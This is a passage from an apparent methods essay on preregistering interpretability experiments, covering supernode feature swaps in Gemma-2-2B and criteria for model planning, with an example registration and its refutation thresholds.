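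*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for cardiovascular disease, funded by the same US institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57 percent) found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Of the 25 published later, when researchers had to register their main outcome in advance, 2 (8 percent) did. Twelve of those 25 reported a benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. Without registration, some of their investigators could have presented that measure as the main outcome.

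The comparison can't isolate the effect of registration, because other things also changed around 2000. Standard treatment had improved, which makes it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, and earlier trials may already have found the most effective drugs.

*An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 152 ordinary psychology papers with 71 registered reports from the same period. In a registered report, a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before the results are known. Ninety-six percent of the ordinary papers supported their first hypothesis, compared with 44 percent of the registered reports. But researchers chose the registered format themselves, and may have used it for riskier hypotheses. Many of the registered reports were also replications, which researchers often attempt because they doubt the original finding. The format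 also stops journals from rejecting papers for negative results, so the gap reflects more than the effect of a public plan.

These gaps are too large to ignore, but we can't use them to estimate how many supernode results would disappear under registration. They do suggest that the choice of outcome is the one to worry about most. A supernode intervention changes thousands of token probabilities and feature activations, so a researcher has even more outcomes to choose from than in a heart trial.

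### Planned and completed swaps

The closest thing to a preregistration for supernodes is a plan that Birardi made public in November 2025, before running any interventions on his groups. The 2026 paper carried out part of that plan.

| Planned in November 2025 | Reported in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Set the "say Austin" features to 0. "Austin" should become less likely, and other capitals or "Texas" more likely. | No separate test. Each swap suppresses some features and amplifies others at the same time. |
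| Swap in features for California. The answer should shift towards "Sacramento". | Swaps of the state groups alone, for all 2,450 ordered pairs of states. |
| Replace the city, state and capital groups together. The model should give the new capital. | Done for the same 2,450 pairs, and for three new domains. |
| Run the interventions with attention frozen and with attention free. | Attention free only. |
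| Use near-miss entities and plausible wrong capitals as negative controls. | Random and influence-matched features instead. Near-miss probe prompts are left for future work. |

The plan also listed results that would make Birardi revise or abandon the method, including removing the "say Austin" features with no effect on "Austin", and steering with unpredictable effects. These are real failure conditions, but the plan gave no steering factor or minimum success rate. At the default settings, 31.4 percent of the state swaps produced the target capital. Without a minimum set in advance, a supporter could call that a success because random features did far worse, while a critic could call it unpredictable because more than two in three swaps failed.

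The headline figure of 72.8 percent depends on choosing the best combination of groups for each pair and searching for a better steering factor, neither of which was in the plan. Another condition, that simpler clustering methods did equally well, remains largely untested. Birardi and Paulo list the lack of a comparison with other grouping methods as a limitation.

The team froze one important part of the procedure, the thresholds for sorting features, after refining them on a few pilot circuits and before the main run of 44,596 interventions. The results of that run therefore couldn't influence which features went into each group. Freezing matters most for the books, products and paintings, which the team had not used to develop the method. Readers could have checked that the thresholds came first if the paper had cited a dated public copy of them.

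The paper contradicts itself about threshold sensitivity. Its limitations section calls this sensitivity "unmeasured" and says the team ran no formal sweep of 10 to 20 percent, but an appendix reports that changing the thresholds by 10 percent altered the roles of very few features. The limitations section may be out of date. However, the appendix does not report new swaps with the altered groups, so the effect on the success rate is still unknown.

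After seeing results, Birardi and Paulo also changed the scoring rule, demoted one measure and reran one control. They disclose and explain all three changes. They could still have made these changes if they had preregistered the study, but readers could then have expected the swap results under both the original scoring rule and the new one.

### Conditions for claiming that a model plans

Research on whether models plan ahead shows more clearly what public criteria can do. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a line of verse ending in "grab it" and found features for "rabbit" and "habit" active on the newline character, before the model had written any of the second line. When the team suppressed those features and injected "green", the last word of the second line changed only if they intervened at the newline. Researchers could now test that specific claim on other models.

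Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, a model plans only if it has an internal representation of a word or concept t that

1. causes it to output t at a position n + k, where k > 1 (forward planning), and
2. causes it to write a context in which t fits (backward planning).

The example resembles the Dallas prompt. After reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin". If removing that representation prevents the model from later outputting "Austin", the first condition holds. The second requires the representation to cause the word "is" as well, which is unlikely, because a model can predict "is" without representing the capital.

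Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where "an" is correct because "accountant" comes next. Only the 14-billion-parameter model reliably chose "an" when it was correct. A program selected the planning features using a fixed rule based on the tokens they promote and the text that activates them. On sentences that called for "an", setting these features to 0 made correct answers less likely, and multiplying them by 5 made "an" more likely where the model had been wrong. Multiplying random active features didn't help.

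When the team repeated the test with all other features frozen, the effects were much weaker, so the planning features must work partly through other features. In rhyming couplets, the models often identified a rhyme early, but even the large ones seldom planned far ahead. Because the two conditions are separate, the results could support the first and count against the second.

The conditions appeared in April 2026 together with these results, so the paper is not a preregistration. The poetry experiment, public since March 2025, inspired them. Two other groups had already published their own criteria, also alongside their results. *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* (Nainani et al., 2025) found that Gemma-2-2B improvised on a poem task where Claude 3.5 Haiku had planned. *What's the plan?* (Maar et al., 2026) reported evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models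 with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The verdicts differ partly because the teams measured planning differently. Shared criteria would make it easier to tell whether the teams disagree about the models.

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested a prediction that was clearly public before he had his data. He split the poetry result into three claims: that the intervention works at only one position, that this position is the newline, and that features for the planned word are active there. In all seven combinations of small open models, transcoders and rhymes that he tested, the intervention worked at only one position, as the first claim predicts. But that position was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word, not at the newline.

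A reviewer of an earlier version objected that any feature might have its largest effect on the last token. Jacopin therefore repeated the test with random features. They too had their largest effect there in 10 of 10 draws for Gemma and 9 of 10 for Llama, though the effects were far smaller. A registered prediction of "one effective position" would have passed in all seven combinations, but that would have been little evidence of planning. A critic prompted this control, which the original design lacked, so it helps to have critics comment on a registration before anyone runs the test.

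Jacopin doesn't claim to have refuted the original result. His models are much smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and he found his features by a different method. His reading is fair, but it means the original claim had no stated scope. If researchers don't say which models a claim covers, its defenders can explain away a failure on any model other than the one first studied.

### A registration for the Dallas supernodes

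The following preregistration would test the hand-built supernodes for Gemma-2-2B. Its numbers are examples, and researchers should set their own after a pilot on a different circuit.

1. **Scope.** The claims cover this version of Gemma-2-2B and questions about the capitals of US states.
2. **Groups.** The registration lists the layer and index of every feature in "Texas", "say Austin" and the other groups. Nobody may add, remove or rename anything afterwards.
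3. **Intervention.** The researchers multiply the "Texas" features by −1 at every token where they are active. They use one range of layers, which they chose on the original Dallas prompt and which ends before the "say Austin" features they will measure.
4. **Held-out prompts.** There are five new wordings of the Dallas question, ten questions about other Texan cities, and ten about cities in other states, half of them southern. A question counts only if the unmodified model already ranks the correct capital first.
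5. **Outcome.** The researchers measure the change in the odds of the correct capital, using its first token.
6. **Controls.** The researchers draw 99 sets of features that match the "Texas" group in their number per layer and, to within 10 percent, in total influence. Every set gets the same intervention.
7. **Earlier runs.** The researchers list every intervention they have already tried on these groups.

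Halving the odds is a substantial but not extreme effect. In the graph that Birardi and Paulo made for the Dallas prompt, "Austin" has a probability of 0.301, or odds of 0.43. Halving those odds would lower the probability to about 0.18.

The controls allow a simple calculation. If c of the 99 control sets have a median effect at least as large as that of the "Texas" group, then

p = (c + 1) / 100.

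With c = 4, p is 0.05. The formula assumes that the "Texas" group would be equally likely to take any rank among the 100 sets if its effect came only from its size, depth and influence.

Each claim needs its own prediction and a specified result that would count against it. The shares in the last two rows are calculated from changes in the log odds on the Dallas questions, so that we can compare effects of different sizes.

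| Claim | Prediction | Result that refutes it |
|---|---|---|
| The features affect the answer | The odds of "Austin" at least halve on four of the five Dallas questions, and c is at most 4 | The odds halve on no more than one question, or c is 20 or more |
| The features represent Texas | The odds of "Austin" at least halve for eight of the ten other Texan cities, while the odds of capitals such as "Tallahassee" and "Springfield" change by less than a tenth for eight of the ten cities elsewhere | The odds halve for fewer than five Texan cities, or for three or more cities elsewhere |
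| The features act as a unit | No single feature produces more than half of the group's effect | One feature alone produces at least 80 percent of it |
| "Texas" works through "say Austin" | Holding the "say Austin" features at their original values removes at least half of the effect | Holding them removes less than a fifth |

Any result between the two outcomes is inconclusive, and researchers should state this in the registration. Otherwise, they may decide how to interpret such a result after seeing which outcome it is closer to.

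The second row separates "Texas" from "southern states" and "where Dallas is". A prediction of no change passes automatically if the "Texas" features are inactive on a question, so the paper should also report how many were active on each question.

Researchers who want to claim that an intervention does more than suppress "Austin" can also predict which answer will replace it. "Another state's capital" would have been a good prediction for Lin's demonstration, which produced "Albany".

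### Exploration, secret runs and fixed factors

Preregistration applies only to the test that follows exploration. Circuit tracing is largely exploratory because researchers usually don't know what an attribution graph will contain until they open it, and banning unplanned work would prevent most discoveries. A researcher can spend two hours regrouping features on the Dallas prompt, register the resulting groups, and then test them on new prompts. If a surprising pattern turns up during the test, the paper can report it as exploratory. The test adds little work, because there are many American cities to ask about and each question takes seconds to run.

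That speed creates a different problem, because anyone can run a test on a public model, see that it works and register it afterwards. Nobody knows the outcome of a heart trial when it is properly registered, so its registration date is better evidence that the prediction came before the result than the date on a supernode test.

However, a researcher who does this and hides the earlier runs is deliberately deceiving people. Confirmation bias is not deliberate, so registration can still help honest researchers by making them commit to a threshold and list earlier runs they might otherwise forget.

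The objection that a fixed factor may miss real effects is harder to answer. In the seven combinations that Jacopin tested, the best strength ranged from 1 to 25. The successful searches by Birardi and Paulo clustered around factors of 2.4 and 6.9, although their default was 20. If they had registered 20 as the only factor, many swaps that worked at a lower factor would have counted as failures. Raising the factor to 50, 100 or 200 didn't make any of 80 near misses succeed.

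A fixed factor need not weaken an intervention much if researchers choose it well. Jacopin compares his best result with an earlier one at a fixed strength of 10 in the two combinations where steering was strong enough to change the text. For Gemma, the probability of the injected word was 0.482 in the best result and 0.457 at the fixed strength. For Llama, it was 0.853 and 0.777.

Researchers can also register a rule for choosing the factor. Birardi and Paulo measured how far each swap changed the model's output probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is 0 when nothing changes. In 30 observations, no swap succeeded at a divergence of 12 or more. For most pairs, the divergence rose almost in a straight line with the factor M:

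KL ≈ aM + b.

For the swap from Kansas to Oklahoma, a was 0.318 and b was 8.28, so the divergence reaches 12 at M = (12 − 8.28)/0.318, or about 11.7. Their rule takes 80 percent of this value and rounds down, which gives a factor of 9. The rule depends on how much the output changes, not on whether the expected answer appears, so it can't favor a factor for confirming the label. The limit of 12 came from only 30 observations, and a registration should include a test of it on new swaps.

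Even with a good rule, a failed test refutes the claim only at the registered intervention strength. Researchers can try other strengths afterwards, but a success at one of them suggests a new hypothesis, which they need to test on new prompts.

### Held-out prompts and full grids

To prevent secret runs, researchers can give their frozen groups and predictions to another party that holds the prompts. That party chooses the cities and wordings, runs the interventions and publishes everything. To prove that the prompts didn't change, it can first publish a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the list of prompts. The list should include a long random string, or someone could guess likely sets of cities and check them against the code.

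A researcher could still test every large American city in advance, but groups that give the predicted result for all of them would already support much of what the name "Texas" implies. The groups might work only with one wording, so whoever chooses the test prompts should also ask different questions, such as where the governor of the state works. That person also needs a written rule for choosing prompts, because otherwise a sceptic could pick questions that the model barely understands, or a friend of the researcher could pick easy ones.

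The alternative is to report every setting instead of one, so readers can see whether the effect depends on the choice. Jacopin tested every combination of eight strengths and 20 to 32 positions. Anyone can check such a grid by rerunning it, because the model is public, but there is no comparable way to check what researchers already knew when they registered a prediction.

Researchers who test a full grid still have to make some decisions in advance. At a factor of 200, Birardi and Paulo typically got text dominated by a single frequent token, so including many extreme factors would make any supernode look unreliable. Leaving out every factor that fails would have the opposite effect. Researchers should therefore register which settings belong in the grid and in how many of them the prediction must hold, and run the control sets at the same settings. The grid doesn't cover the choice of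 features and names, so those must stay frozen.
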